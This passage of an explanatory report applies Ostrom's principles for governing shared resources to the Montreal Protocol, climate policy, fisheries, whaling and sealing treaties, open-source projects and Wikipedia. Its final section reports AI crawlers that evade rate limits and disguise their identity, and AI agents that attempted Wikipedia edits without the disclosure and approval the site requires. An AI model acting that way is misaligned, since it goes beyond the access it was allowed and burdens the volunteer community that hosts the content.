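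Finally, the members kept revising the rules. The original text only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a phase-out by 1996. For chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the schedule for everyone, so no single country can block the change. Negotiators could also compare very different chemicals by a single number, their ozone-depletion potential, and deal with the worst first.

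Epstein and colleagues recorded graduated sanctions as absent and suggested that they may matter less between nations. But the trade ban was a sanction, and the protocol's procedure for members that break the rules starts with assistance, moves to cautions and ends with suspending privileges. That looks fairly graduated to me, even if members have rarely gone beyond the first step.

Independent monitoring has mattered too. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers didn't need the violators' cooperation to trace much of the increase to eastern China, because they could use measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Emissions then fell.

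All of this comes from one case, so we cannot tell which features were essential. The substitutes may account for most of the result.

### Many small efforts on climate

Climate change and ozone depletion both invite free riding, but the temptation is stronger with climate. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) concludes that the Montreal Protocol offers lessons for climate policy, not a role model. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing down CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country took part. This made the group of countries "privileged" in Olson's sense, because one member stood to gain enough to act alone. Few governments have expected such a return from cutting carbon dioxide, which comes from most of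 the economy. Coal companies also usually can't sell the replacement for their product, as DuPont could with CFCs. Stern notes that parts of the American coal and oil industries helped to organise opposition to climate science.

In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Ostrom proposed a polycentric approach, in which cities, companies, regions and countries would act without waiting for a global treaty. She argued mainly that cutting emissions has local benefits as well as global ones. Suppose a city can buy cleaner buses for 30 units, and the reduced warming is worth 100 to the world but very little to the city itself. If cleaner air and lower fuel bills are worth 35 to its residents, the city will buy the buses anyway. If the buses cost 60, it won't, even though the world would be better off. Polycentric action can therefore begin without a treaty, but local benefits alone won't produce every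 cut worth making. Ostrom also warned that polluters might move to places with weaker rules, and that some participants would claim credit for cuts they had not made.

Building governance from the bottom up has some theoretical support. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* simulates groups that face a shared risk of disaster and vote locally on whether to reward cooperators or punish the rest. Cooperation was higher than under earlier designs, especially when the risk was low, but the simulation did not include players comparable to an oil company.

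The record so far is mixed. The biggest success is probably solar power. A few countries, notably Germany and China, subsidised it for their own reasons, and the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023. This gave the world a substitute for fossil fuels without a treaty requiring it. Cities have had more modest success. Angel Hsu and colleagues found in 2020 that about 60 percent of roughly 1,000 European cities with voluntary targets were on track to meet them, but national and European climate laws also applied to these cities and may explain much of the progress.

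Voluntary carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their own emissions, have done worse. Benedict Probst and colleagues estimated in 2024 that less than 16 percent of the credits they examined represented real reductions. Ostrom had feared this kind of false crediting, and Stern's demand for independent monitors is meant to prevent it.

Global emissions were still rising in 2024, and the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. Emissions would presumably be higher without the local efforts, but those efforts have not replaced binding limits. In January 2026 the European Union began applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and several other goods, which is closer to the Montreal Protocol's approach. The charge reduces the advantage of producing these goods in places that do not charge for emissions.

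### When mistakes are permanent

The fishers of Alanya experimented for more than ten years before they had a rota that worked. A bad year cost them some income, but the fish came back, so the fishers could try again. If any new set of rules has a one in four chance of working, a group that can make ten independent attempts has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one good set (1 − 0.75¹⁰), compared with 25 percent for a group that gets one attempt. Real attempts are not independent, and a group that learns from failure should do better than 94 percent over ten attempts, so being limited to one lowers its chances even more.

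Stern gives several reasons why users of a global commons have so few chances to get its management right. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for at least a thousand years, and extinct species do not return. The systems are hard to understand and are changing, so past experience can mislead. Users who are unsure how much a resource can bear are also tempted to believe the most optimistic estimate. Stern suggests rules suited to these conditions, such as a carbon budget for a period of, say, 40 years instead of a target for a single future year, because warming depends on total emissions.

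Polycentric governance restores some of the learning that is lost when a commons is global. If one city taxes traffic and another builds railways, both can see which policy cuts more emissions. But neither can find out by experiment how much warming the Greenland ice sheet can withstand. Researchers including Johan Rockström have proposed treating such tipping elements, parts of the Earth system that can shift abruptly into a new state, as "planetary commons" that need collective governance. The New Institute's *Planetary commons fostering global cooperation to safeguard critical Earth system functions* includes major forests among these commons. Many of those forests lie within national borders, so under the proposal states would have to accept outside limits on land they consider their own.

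New technologies can create the same difficulty. Stern extends the principles to technologies whose users benefit while exposing other people to risk, which he calls common-pool hazards. Here people create a shared danger rather than deplete a useful resource, as in Ostrom's cases. *Generic Lessons about Risks* notes that developers often know most about a technology and have some informal influence over one another, which is a basis for self-government. They can also escape a regulator by moving abroad. The report favours combining government rules, markets and agreed norms, partly because people who are good at evading rules find it harder to evade several kinds at once.

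With a hazard of this kind, one participant can endanger everyone even if all the others are careful. Nine of ten fishers save most of the fish by holding back, but if nine of ten laboratories eliminate the risk of a catastrophic accident and the tenth keeps a 5 percent annual risk, everyone still faces that 5 percent. *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) singles out technologies that one group can deploy alone, such as some forms of geo-engineering, as especially urgent for this reason. Graduated sanctions are a poor fit here, as in the drought at Shiwa, because a single offence can do too much harm.

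*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes another problem with waiting for evidence. By the time people know enough about a technology to choose a response, they may have too little control over it to carry that response out. The risk tends to be easier to manage when people understand how the harm would occur, even if the technology is new. The chemistry of CFCs was largely known by 1974, so governments could sign the Montreal Protocol a year before an expert panel organised by NASA reported that human activity was depleting the ozone layer.

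## Can mobile fleets and sovereign states share fish and whales?

Governments have been trying to share fish, seals and whales for more than a century, so the record is longer for the sea than for the atmosphere. The groups were sometimes small. In the early 1960s, only five countries sent whaling fleets to the Antarctic. But each country could leave any agreement it disliked, and its ships could follow the animals over long distances.

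### Why a fleet that can leave takes everything

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compared roving bandits with stationary ones. A roving bandit takes all he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit settles down and steals through taxes, and he leaves his victims enough to make producing worthwhile because he will take a share next year too. In China in the 1920s, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily, but most of those in his territory apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who came and went. This need not mean Feng was kinder, since he had a stake in next year's output.

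Fishing rights can create the same stake. On many Pacific islands, a clan, chief or family controlled fishing from the beach to the outer edge of the reef. Johannes (1978) argued that it was in these owners' interest to fish moderately, because they would receive all the benefit of later catches. A visiting fleet is in White Wolf's position.

The choice depends on three numbers. Suppose fish left in the water increase by a proportion *g* over the year, the fisher expects to catch a share *s* of the result, and the money from catching them today would earn a return *r* elsewhere. Waiting pays only if

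*s*(1 + *g*) > 1 + *r*

If fish stocks regrow by 20 percent a year and money returns 5 percent, fishers gain by waiting only if they expect to catch more than 87.5 percent of the fish they leave, including regrowth. A fleet that expects to catch a tenth can expect 0.12 tons next year for every ton it leaves now. The chance to move on also raises the return, *r*. If a boat can make 30 percent on its money in an untouched bay down the coast, even the sole owner of the first bay does better by emptying it.

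Slow breeders are in danger for the same reason. The mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in 1973 that if a whale herd grows by 4 percent a year and money earns 7 percent, a sole owner may profit most by killing the herd and banking the proceeds. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) found in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that when profit is not proportional to the catch, extinction pays only if the stock is small to begin with. A secure owner might therefore conserve a large herd but exterminate a depleted one.

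### From Japan's urchins to Maine's

In *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (2006), Berkes, Hughes and colleagues applied Olson's term "roving bandits" to fisheries and argued that exploitation can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond. One of their examples was the sea urchin, whose roe is a delicacy in Japan. After Japan's own stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, its buyers turned to Korea, the American Pacific coast, Mexico, Chile, Russia and eventually the north-west Atlantic.

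Johnson, Wilson and colleagues report in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons* that Maine landed 1.4 million pounds of urchins in 1987, after two years with no recorded landings. The state first required a permit in 1992. The catch peaked at about 42 million pounds in 1993, and by 1994 nearly 3,000 people had licences. Maine then stopped issuing new ones. In 1996 it started an advisory council of fishers and scientists, roughly as Ostrom's third principle recommends, but the catch had already fallen to 25.8 million pounds. By 2009 the catch was 1.45 million pounds.

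The council was late and worked on the wrong scale. Urchins live in patches on underwater ledges, and the processes that renew a patch operate over distances of tens of metres, up to about two hundred, but the state managed the whole coast as two zones. A diver who left a ledge alone had no reason to expect it to be untouched the following week, and Johnson (2013) concludes that every patch was in effect open access.

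The buyers moved more than the boats did, so boats from elsewhere were not solely to blame. The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* includes market forces among the bandits, along with long-distance harvesters. In the report, study co-author Bob Steneck says Maine had 1,500 urchin harvesters of its own, almost all of whom had gone out of business. Coastal residents had harvested the urchins ledge by ledge until few were left, so keeping outsiders away from Maine would not have been enough.

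The sea cucumber trade has since spread even faster. *Contagious exploitation of marine resources* (Eriksson, Osterblom and colleagues, 2015) used Hong Kong's import records to trace China's supply. The number of source countries rose from 35 in 1996 to 83 in 2011. Exports from the ten countries that had led in 1996 fell by almost half, but new suppliers made up the difference, so buyers saw little change in total supply.

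Eriksson and colleagues found that neither the quality of a country's government nor its distance from Hong Kong explained when its fishery opened, though they had expected the trade to reach weakly governed countries first. Better government may still help once a fishery exists, but the result suggests that ordinary administrative competence does not protect against a buyer who arrives before there are any rules. Berkes and colleagues likewise concluded, in a passage excerpted in *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), that the restraining institutions have to be in place before the resource is at risk.

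### Zones, ports and catch documents

The most important remedy has been to give coastal states exclusive rights. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, a state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shore. More than 90 percent of the world's marine catch comes from these zones. In the formula, the zones raise *s* for the state, though not necessarily for any of its fishers. Canada pushed most foreign trawlers off its Atlantic cod grounds after 1977, but then let its own fleet overfish them and had to close the northern cod fishery in 1992.

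Port controls can reach ships that avoid patrol boats, because a ship has to land its catch somewhere. The Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, obliges its members to turn away or inspect foreign vessels they suspect of illegal fishing. But such a vessel needs only one lax port, so the agreement becomes more useful as more countries join.

The case of the Patagonian toothfish shows why it also helps to track the catch to market. This valuable deep-water species lives around the remote islands of the Southern Ocean. When Britain tightened enforcement in the south-west Atlantic in the 1990s, the fleets moved to South Africa's Prince Edward Islands, where the stock collapsed within a few years. Eriksson and colleagues report that the fleets then moved to French and later Australian islands. Some owners switched their vessels' registration from countries that belonged to the regional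 commission to countries with weak controls.

Each patrol had pushed illegal fishing into neighboring waters, much as the monitored villages in Uganda had moved their tree cutting elsewhere. In 2000 the commission began requiring a document that tracks each toothfish catch from ship to importer. This reduced the value of an illegal catch wherever the ship had taken it. Reported illegal fishing fell steeply over the next decade, although patrols and the decline of the stocks must also have contributed.

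### The whaling race

Whaling companies tried to limit their catch before governments did. In the 1930–31 season, 41 factory ships, which processed whales at sea, worked in the Antarctic, and overproduction halved the price of whale oil. According to *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, by Sidney Holt, a biologist who later advised on whale stocks, the Norwegian and British companies that dominated the industry then gave each expedition a quota it could sell. The catch fell by about a third.

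The arrangement held for two seasons. Then Unilever, a major whaler and the leading buyer of oil, stopped cooperating, and Germany and Japan sent their own fleets. By 1937–38 the Antarctic fleets were killing 46,000 whales a season. The companies could restrain themselves only while almost nobody else had the ships and gunners to compete, and higher oil prices gave others a reason to obtain both.

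In 1946 fifteen governments signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which first met in 1949. The IWC adopted the whaling companies' measure, the "blue whale unit", which equalled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, in rough proportion to the oil they yielded. The Antarctic limit was 16,000 units a season. Three scientists had arrived at this number without knowing how many whales there were, and one of them admitted that it was a little too high.

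The unit suited oil sellers but was disastrous for the rarest whales. A crew hunting fin whales, which were still common, might come across one of the last blue whales. Killing it used up one unit, the same as two fins, but took one chase instead of two. Hunting only blue whales would have become unprofitable once they were scarce, but income from fin whales covered the voyage, so crews could go on killing blue whales whenever they met them. Scientists and some governments argued for separate limits from the mid-1950s, but the IWC did not abandon the unit in the Antarctic until 1972.

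The convention also forbade the IWC from dividing the limit among countries or ships. All the fleets hunted until an office in Norway estimated that they had reached the total, and then the season closed. Members called this race the "Whaling Olympics". Any whale that one fleet left for next week might go to another, so *s* was low even within a single summer. Companies responded by increasing the number of catcher boats from 216 in the 1949–50 season to 270 in 1951–52. The catch stayed at about 16,000 units, so the average boat's catch fell from 74 units to 59.

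When the IWC did try to lower the limit, any government could object within 90 days and was then free to ignore the decision. *Too Much Is Never Enough* reports that seven countries objected to a cut to 14,500 units in the mid-1950s. One objection also gave the other members extra time to lodge their own, so a single refusal could lead to every member being exempt before the season began. Ostrom's villagers also promised restraint only if others did the same, but they tolerated a few cheats.

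The whaling countries tried to end the race by agreeing on national shares outside the IWC. The talks began in 1958 and took about four years, during which Norway and the Netherlands left the convention and the others set their own limits. The Dutch once turned down a bonus of 80 units because they wanted 90. They got 6 percent of the total, or 900 units, and caught 457 in the first season under the agreement. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen thought the Dutch just wanted to delay any agreement, since their company could hunt freely until there was one. As with the oil companies, having only a few large parties did not make agreement easy.

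A committee of three independent scientists, including Holt, finally assessed the stocks in the early 1960s. The limit dropped to 9,000 units in 1963–64 and 4,500 two seasons later, but by then the stocks were severely depleted.

### Catches that nobody checked

One of the five countries, the Soviet Union, had been ignoring the limits all along. In 1948 it began a secret programme of illegal whaling, which scientists revealed after the Cold War. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that its fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. In the Antarctic they killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710. State planners set the fleets' targets without regard to how many whales there were, so captains had far more to fear from missing a target than from the IWC.

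The false figures also led the IWC to make worse rules. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males. It therefore lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 metres to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards the smaller females, which the hidden catches had already depleted.

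Until 1972 the inspectors on each factory ship worked for the ship's own government. Norway proposed international observers in the mid-1950s, but the Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, kept delaying them. It refused to discuss observers until every whaling country had rejoined the convention, then until all had ratified the shares, then until they had renegotiated them. When observers did come aboard, the Soviet Union and Japan placed them on each other's ships. Some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and kept quiet, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. A farmer at a Valencian canal gate, by contrast, had a reason to watch his neighbour, because he wanted the water that his neighbour might steal.

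Other whaling countries had suspected the Soviet Union since the 1950s. The convention gave them no way to report another member's offences, and Norwegian officials feared that a public accusation would drive the Soviets out. So the members kept everyone in the agreement by not asking whether everyone was complying. Japan also falsified some of its figures.

In 1982 the IWC voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect from the 1985–86 season. Many countries that did not hunt whales had joined by then, and they cast many of the winning votes. Norway objected and still hunts legally. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It then kept whaling under a clause that allows hunting for research, until the International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme in 2014.

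Japan left the IWC in 2019, stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and now hunts commercially in its own waters. Parsons (2026), in *The evolution of the International Whaling Commission*, writes that subjects such as pollution and whale watching now matter to the commissioners at least as much as catch limits do. Several humpback populations have recovered strongly, but Antarctic blue whales remain at a small fraction of their former number. The moratorium contributed to the recovery, but it is a poor example of users governing themselves, because most of the users had already gone out of business and non-users outvoted the rest.

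### Paying sealers to stay ashore

A better treaty covered the northern fur seal forty years before the Whaling Olympics. The seals breed on a few North Pacific islands, which in 1911 belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. Hunters on land could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with many females. Sealers at sea shot any seal that surfaced and lost many of the bodies. When they killed a nursing mother, her pup starved on the beach.

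The United States took large royalties from the sealskins of Alaska's Pribilof Islands, as NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* notes, so it had the most to lose. In 1897 it banned its own citizens from sealing at sea and proposed a conference. *North Pacific Sealing Convention* records that Britain, which acted for Canada, declined to take part. Canadian and later Japanese sealers kept hunting, and the American ban left more seals for them.

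In July 1911 the four powers signed a treaty that banned sealing at sea north of the 30th parallel. The New Zealand Gazette's *Fur Seal Convention Text* shows that members could seize offending ships outside another state's territory. The copy kept by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1912), shows that they also agreed not to let sealers use their ports. Members also agreed to keep out skins taken at sea, and London was the centre of the trade.

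To persuade Canada and Japan to sign, the United States and Russia each agreed to give them 15 percent of the skins taken on its islands every year. Japan gave each of the other three countries 10 percent of its own smaller harvest. Economists call such transfers side payments.

They worked because sealing at sea destroyed more value than it produced. Suppose it earned Canada and Japan 10 units each but cut the American island harvest from 100 units to 40. If both stopped and each received 15 percent of the 100, each would be 5 units better off, and the United States would keep 70 instead of 40. A country that cheated would risk its 15 units to regain 10, and might lose its ships as well. Because the payments were a share of the harvest, all four countries also gained as the herd grew.

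The negotiators foresaw that this could tempt owners to keep killing in a bad year just to pay their partners. A clause in the New Zealand Gazette's *International Treaty Text* allowed a halt to both killing and payments if the Pribilof herd fell below 100,000. The herd instead grew from a few hundred thousand to well over a million by 1940. Japan then gave notice, complaining that the seals ate too many fish, and the treaty lapsed in 1941. The four countries made a similar treaty in 1957.

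In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett considers the treaty one of the few environmental agreements that changed what states did. It had advantages that whaling agreements lacked, because seals have to come ashore on islands that somebody owns, and the owners had enough at stake to pay everyone else. No country owned the whales' breeding grounds, so nobody could collect the gains from restraint and share them out.

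### Tuna from disgrace to recovery

Most fish that cross borders or live on the high seas now fall under regional fisheries management organisations, in which coastal states and fishing nations set joint limits. Sarika Cullis-Suzuki and Daniel Pauly graded 18 of these organisations in *Failing the High Seas* (2010). The average score was 57 percent for their written rules and 49 percent for their actions. About two thirds of the managed stocks with enough data were overfished or depleted.

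The commission that manages Atlantic bluefin tuna, a fish that can sell for tens of thousands of dollars in Japan, had the worst reputation. In 2006 its scientists advised a limit of about 15,000 tonnes a year for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. The member governments set the 2007 limit at 29,500 tonnes, and their fleets caught about 61,000 by the scientists' estimate. An independent panel reported in 2008 that people widely regarded this record as "an international disgrace".

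Monaco then proposed a worldwide ban on trade in the fish under CITES, the treaty on endangered species. Governments rejected the ban in March 2010, but the threat had already led the tuna commission to cut the limit to 13,500 tonnes for 2010. The commission also shortened the season, put observers on the large net boats, deducted catches over quota from later quotas and required documents to accompany the fish to the buyer. Japan, which bought most of the catch, turned away fish without these documents.

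The stock recovered faster than most scientists had expected. In 2022 the commission agreed on a formula that adjusts the limit automatically as the estimated stock changes, which leaves less to bargain over each year. The limit for 2026 to 2028 is about 48,000 tonnes a year.

Several good breeding years also helped the bluefin recover. Cheating continued on a smaller scale. In 2018 Europol broke up a ring that it believed was selling 2,500 tonnes of illegal bluefin a year. Still, the same governments made the rules before and after the reform. The difference was that they could now see the catches and feared losing the whole market. The threat of a trade ban put some of the same pressure on them to cooperate as the prospect of a judge's ruling had put on the water users of Los Angeles.

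### Selling fishing days in the Pacific

Eight Pacific island states, including Kiribati, Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu, have turned the mobility of fleets to their advantage. About half the world's skipjack, the tuna most often canned, comes from their waters. For decades each state sold access separately to much richer fishing nations. If one island state asked for a higher price, the fleet could follow the tuna into a neighbour's zone, so the islands received only a few percent of the fish's value.

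Since 2007 the eight countries have sold large net boats fishing days instead of general access. Together with the territory of Tokelau, they agree on a total of roughly 45,000 days a year and divide it among themselves. None may sell a day for less than a common minimum, which reached $8,000 in the mid-2010s, so a fleet can't get below that price by moving to another member's zone. Their income from access rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million a year by the end of the decade.

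The sellers also require an observer on every such boat and bar licence holders from certain patches of high seas between their zones. Fleets accept these conditions because they need access to the zones. Members may trade days with one another, which helps when El Niño, a warm-water phase, draws the tuna east, away from Papua New Guinea and towards Kiribati.

The island states resemble Olson's stationary bandit more than Ostrom's farmers, because they do little of this fishing themselves, charge those who do, and need fish to sell next year. A fishing day is also an imperfect measure, because a bigger, better-equipped boat catches more in one. The larger danger is that the tuna will move towards the high seas. Johann Bell and colleagues projected in 2021 that, with high greenhouse gas emissions, this shift could reduce these boats' catch in the waters of ten Pacific island states by a fifth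 by 2050.

### Fish stocks and new treaties

The FAO's 2025 review covered 2,570 fish stocks worldwide and found 35.5 percent of them overfished, up from about 10 percent in 1974. Among the main tunas, 87 percent of stocks were at sustainable levels, compared with 44 percent for migratory sharks, which tuna boats often catch by accident, and 29 percent for deep-sea species.

These numbers are not directly comparable with Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly's, but they show that a general verdict of failure is out of date. International management now works fairly well for some valuable fish that a known set of fleets targets, but badly for animals that few governments count and few buyers ask about.

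Subsidies make the race worse by paying for boats and fuel that the catch alone would not support. Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated that governments spent $35 billion on their fisheries in 2018, including $22 billion on subsidies that increased fishing capacity. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which came into force in September 2025, bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks unless measures are in place to rebuild them, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body regulates. It leaves most subsidies that increase capacity to further negotiations, and will lapse in 2029 unless members agree on wider rules by then or decide to keep it.

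The High Seas Treaty, in force since January 2026, lets its members create protected areas in waters beyond national control. If they cannot reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can decide. A country may still object, but it has to give one of a few permitted reasons, take equivalent measures where it can and renew the objection every three years. The whaling convention made it much easier to opt out. However, the High Seas Treaty must not undermine the existing fisheries bodies, so it will depend on them for most limits on fishing. It also does not bind countries that do not join.

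### Which principles were missing?

The table gives rough scores for five of these arrangements. "Users" here means the negotiating governments, since individual crews and companies seldom had a vote.

| Principle | Antarctic whaling, 1949–72 | Fur seals, 1911–41 | Bluefin before 2008 | Bluefin since 2010 | Pacific fishing days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Clear boundaries | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
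| 2. Rules that fit | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| 3. Users make the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 4. Accountable monitors | No | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 7. Right to organise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Nested layers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

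The successes had, at least in part, clear boundaries, rules that fit and monitors who answered to the group. The failures had weak boundaries or none, and lacked the other two. These three principles are among those with the strongest support in Cox and colleagues' review of village cases. Participation and the right to organise did not distinguish the successes from the failures, because sovereign states always have both. The whaling countries used theirs to vote for catch limits that were too high. Graduated sanctions did not clearly distinguish them either, since the fur seal treaty succeeded with ship seizure as its first penalty.

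Five arrangements are too few to show which principles matter, particularly when the person scoring them knows how they ended. In every success here, somebody also controlled a place that the catch or the fleet had to pass through, whether a breeding island, a fishing zone or the Japanese market, and could make access depend on obeying the rules. The list of principles omits this condition. The whaling countries might have used the market for whale oil in this way. In 1938 they considered a ban on buying oil from countries outside their agreement, but dropped it in the hope that Japan would join.

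## How are shared knowledge and software governed?

Reading a Wikipedia article leaves just as much of it for the next reader, so readers don't use up shared knowledge as grazing animals use up a pasture. It can still fail in other ways. Too few people may contribute, or contributors may add errors and junk. A company may enclose it behind a paywall or a copyright claim, much as lords enclosed the English pastures. The few people who check, repair and host it may become exhausted.

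In 2007 Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, a librarian at Indiana University, extended the theory of the commons to shared knowledge and software. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) summarizes their argument in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, copying knowledge does not use it up, but the servers that hold it can become congested, and an hour a volunteer spends checking one article cannot be spent on another.

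The legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg then developed a method for studying "knowledge commons". Unlike a lake, an encyclopedia exists only because people have agreed on how to write it, so researchers using the method ask how a community decided what belongs in the resource, who contributes to it, how open it is and what results from it.

### Why most open-source projects fail

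Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, copy and change its code. *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action* (Schweik and English, 2013) reports on a five-year study of 174,333 projects on SourceForge, then the main website for hosting such software. Schweik and English counted a project as a success if it had produced three releases over at least six months and was useful to at least a few people. A tool used by a dozen biologists could therefore count as a success, just as the operating system Linux could.

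Of the 145,475 projects that could be classified, 17 percent had succeeded. Developers had abandoned 46 percent before a first release and 37 percent after one.

Before the first release, surviving projects tended to have leaders who worked long hours and set clear goals. After it, the best predictors of success were downloads, bug reports, leadership and help from people outside the team. A model using such factors correctly classified 448 of 500 projects. This result is weaker than it sounds because a project already needed some users to count as successful, and downloads are a measure of users. The model also relied on a survey that drew usable responses from only 1,403 of the 50,000 people invited.

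Formal rules mattered little in these projects, most of which had one to three developers. Many programmers did not think they had any rules, partly because the software that stored the code already controlled who could change it. Larger projects relied somewhat more on written rules. Most projects had a "benevolent dictator" who made the major decisions, and this was equally true of successes and failures, so Ostrom's third principle, that users help make the rules, did not distinguish successes from failures.

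Many of the developers also cooperated without living in the same community. Of 190 successful projects with several developers, 99 had people working together across continents, and many of these people had rarely or never met.

Olson's theory of free riding applies less strongly to open-source software because many programmers write software they need themselves. Suppose a bug wastes five hours of a programmer's time each month and takes three hours to fix. Fixing it saves the programmer time within a month, however many others benefit. The farmer who patrolled a canal, by contrast, did all the work and got a hundredth of the benefit. Schweik and English conclude that larger groups help open-source projects, contrary to Olson. But their successful projects typically grew by a single developer, so this is better evidence about gaining users than about governing a large group.

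*From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) uses Ostrom's categories of rules to study PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three large projects that supply software for building AI models. Rules about how to submit work generally came first and changed often, while many rules about roles and authority came later. The study covers what the projects wrote down, so it cannot show how well the rules worked.

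### How Wikipedia and Debian keep order

Wikipedia also began under a benevolent dictator, its co-founder Jimmy Wales, before moving to community management (*Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, 2025). Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers since 1993, has a written constitution. The two communities differ most in who can join.

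| Principle | English Wikipedia | Debian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Clear boundaries | Almost anyone can edit most pages, but some disputed pages are open only to experienced editors | Anyone can use the system, but only about 1,000 approved members can vote |
| 2. Rules that fit | Articles about living people need stricter sourcing | Each package has a named maintainer or team |
| 3. Users make the rules | Editors settle policies by discussion | Members elect a leader every year and can overrule the leader by vote |
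| 4. Accountable monitors | Volunteers and their programs check a public record of every edit | Members and users report faults on a public list |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Warnings, then temporary blocks, then bans | Warnings, then suspension or expulsion |
| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | Discussion pages, noticeboards and an elected Arbitration Committee | A committee that rules on technical disputes |
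| 7. Right to organise | The Wikimedia Foundation, which owns the servers, mostly leaves content to the editors | A separate nonprofit holds the money but does not run the project |
| 8. Nested layers | Topic groups within one of more than 300 language editions | Teams within the whole project |

Wikipedia can leave editing open to the public because mistakes there are easy to reverse. If someone replaces a paragraph with an insult, any reader can restore the old version with a few clicks, often in less time than the vandal took to type the insult. In a shared forest, by contrast, nobody can put back a felled tree. Debian requires existing members to vouch for applicants because a bad contribution could do more harm there, reaching millions of computers.

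Wikipedia's editors have defended their right to organise. In 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation banned an experienced administrator for a year without using the community's own procedures. About twenty administrators resigned in protest, and the Arbitration Committee reviewed the case and lifted the ban.

### Leaving with a copy

Unlike fishers, programmers and editors who dislike how a project is run have the right to "fork" it, which means copying the whole project and running the copy separately. A benevolent dictator who ignores the volunteers may therefore lose them, even if they have no vote.

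In 2002 a group of Spanish-speaking Wikipedians left to start their own encyclopedia, partly because they feared advertising. In a comment below *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), an editor called HaeB thinks the threat of such a fork is very likely a major reason Wikipedia still has no ads. Volunteers for the travel guide Wikitravel later took its text from a commercial host and continued it as Wikivoyage.

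A fork copies a project's content but splits its contributors between two versions. Suppose a program needs ten people to maintain it. If it has thirty contributors and they split evenly, both versions can survive. If it has twelve, an even split leaves both versions with too few people, so everyone has a reason to compromise.

The right is also of little use if nobody can make the copy. HaeB pointed out that the Foundation had offered no bulk download of its image library for over a decade. An April 2025 policy limited automated media downloads to 25 megabits per second, or about 100 terabytes a year. The library holds several hundred terabytes, so a full copy would take years without an exemption.

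Wikipedia and Debian are strong evidence that monitoring, graduated sanctions, elected dispute bodies and layers of organisation can work among thousands of strangers in many countries. They do not show that so many strangers will limit what they take from a shared resource, because reading an article or copying software leaves no less for others. Forking also makes limits on use harder to enforce, since people expelled from a project can continue with their own copy. Evidence about restraint has to come from how these communities use the things they can run out of, namely server capacity and volunteers' time.

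### Crawlers and the cost of free content

AI companies collect data for their models with crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Mueller and colleagues at the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers. Bots made about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. The Foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near their readers, but crawlers also request obscure pages, which cost more to serve because they have to come from a main centre. If both percentages cover the same requests, a bot's request is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one.

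The crawlers' owners also escape the usual remedies. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that some ignore the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, get around speed limits or disguise their identity. The Foundation offers heavy users a paid service. But Mueller, replying to HaeB, said that crawlers were also taking material already available through that service or as bulk downloads. Mueller added that companies probably want one tool that works on every website.

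Another, slower danger is that Wikipedia will gain fewer editors and donors from among its readers, because people who get its content from a chatbot that does not credit it are less likely to ever visit the site.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents operated by OpenAI had made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The agents had also attempted edits without the disclosure and community approval that Wikipedia requires of bots, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. OpenAI is among the richest users of the commons, yet the Foundation had to investigate the agents' activity at its own expense.

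### When writing is cheaper than checking

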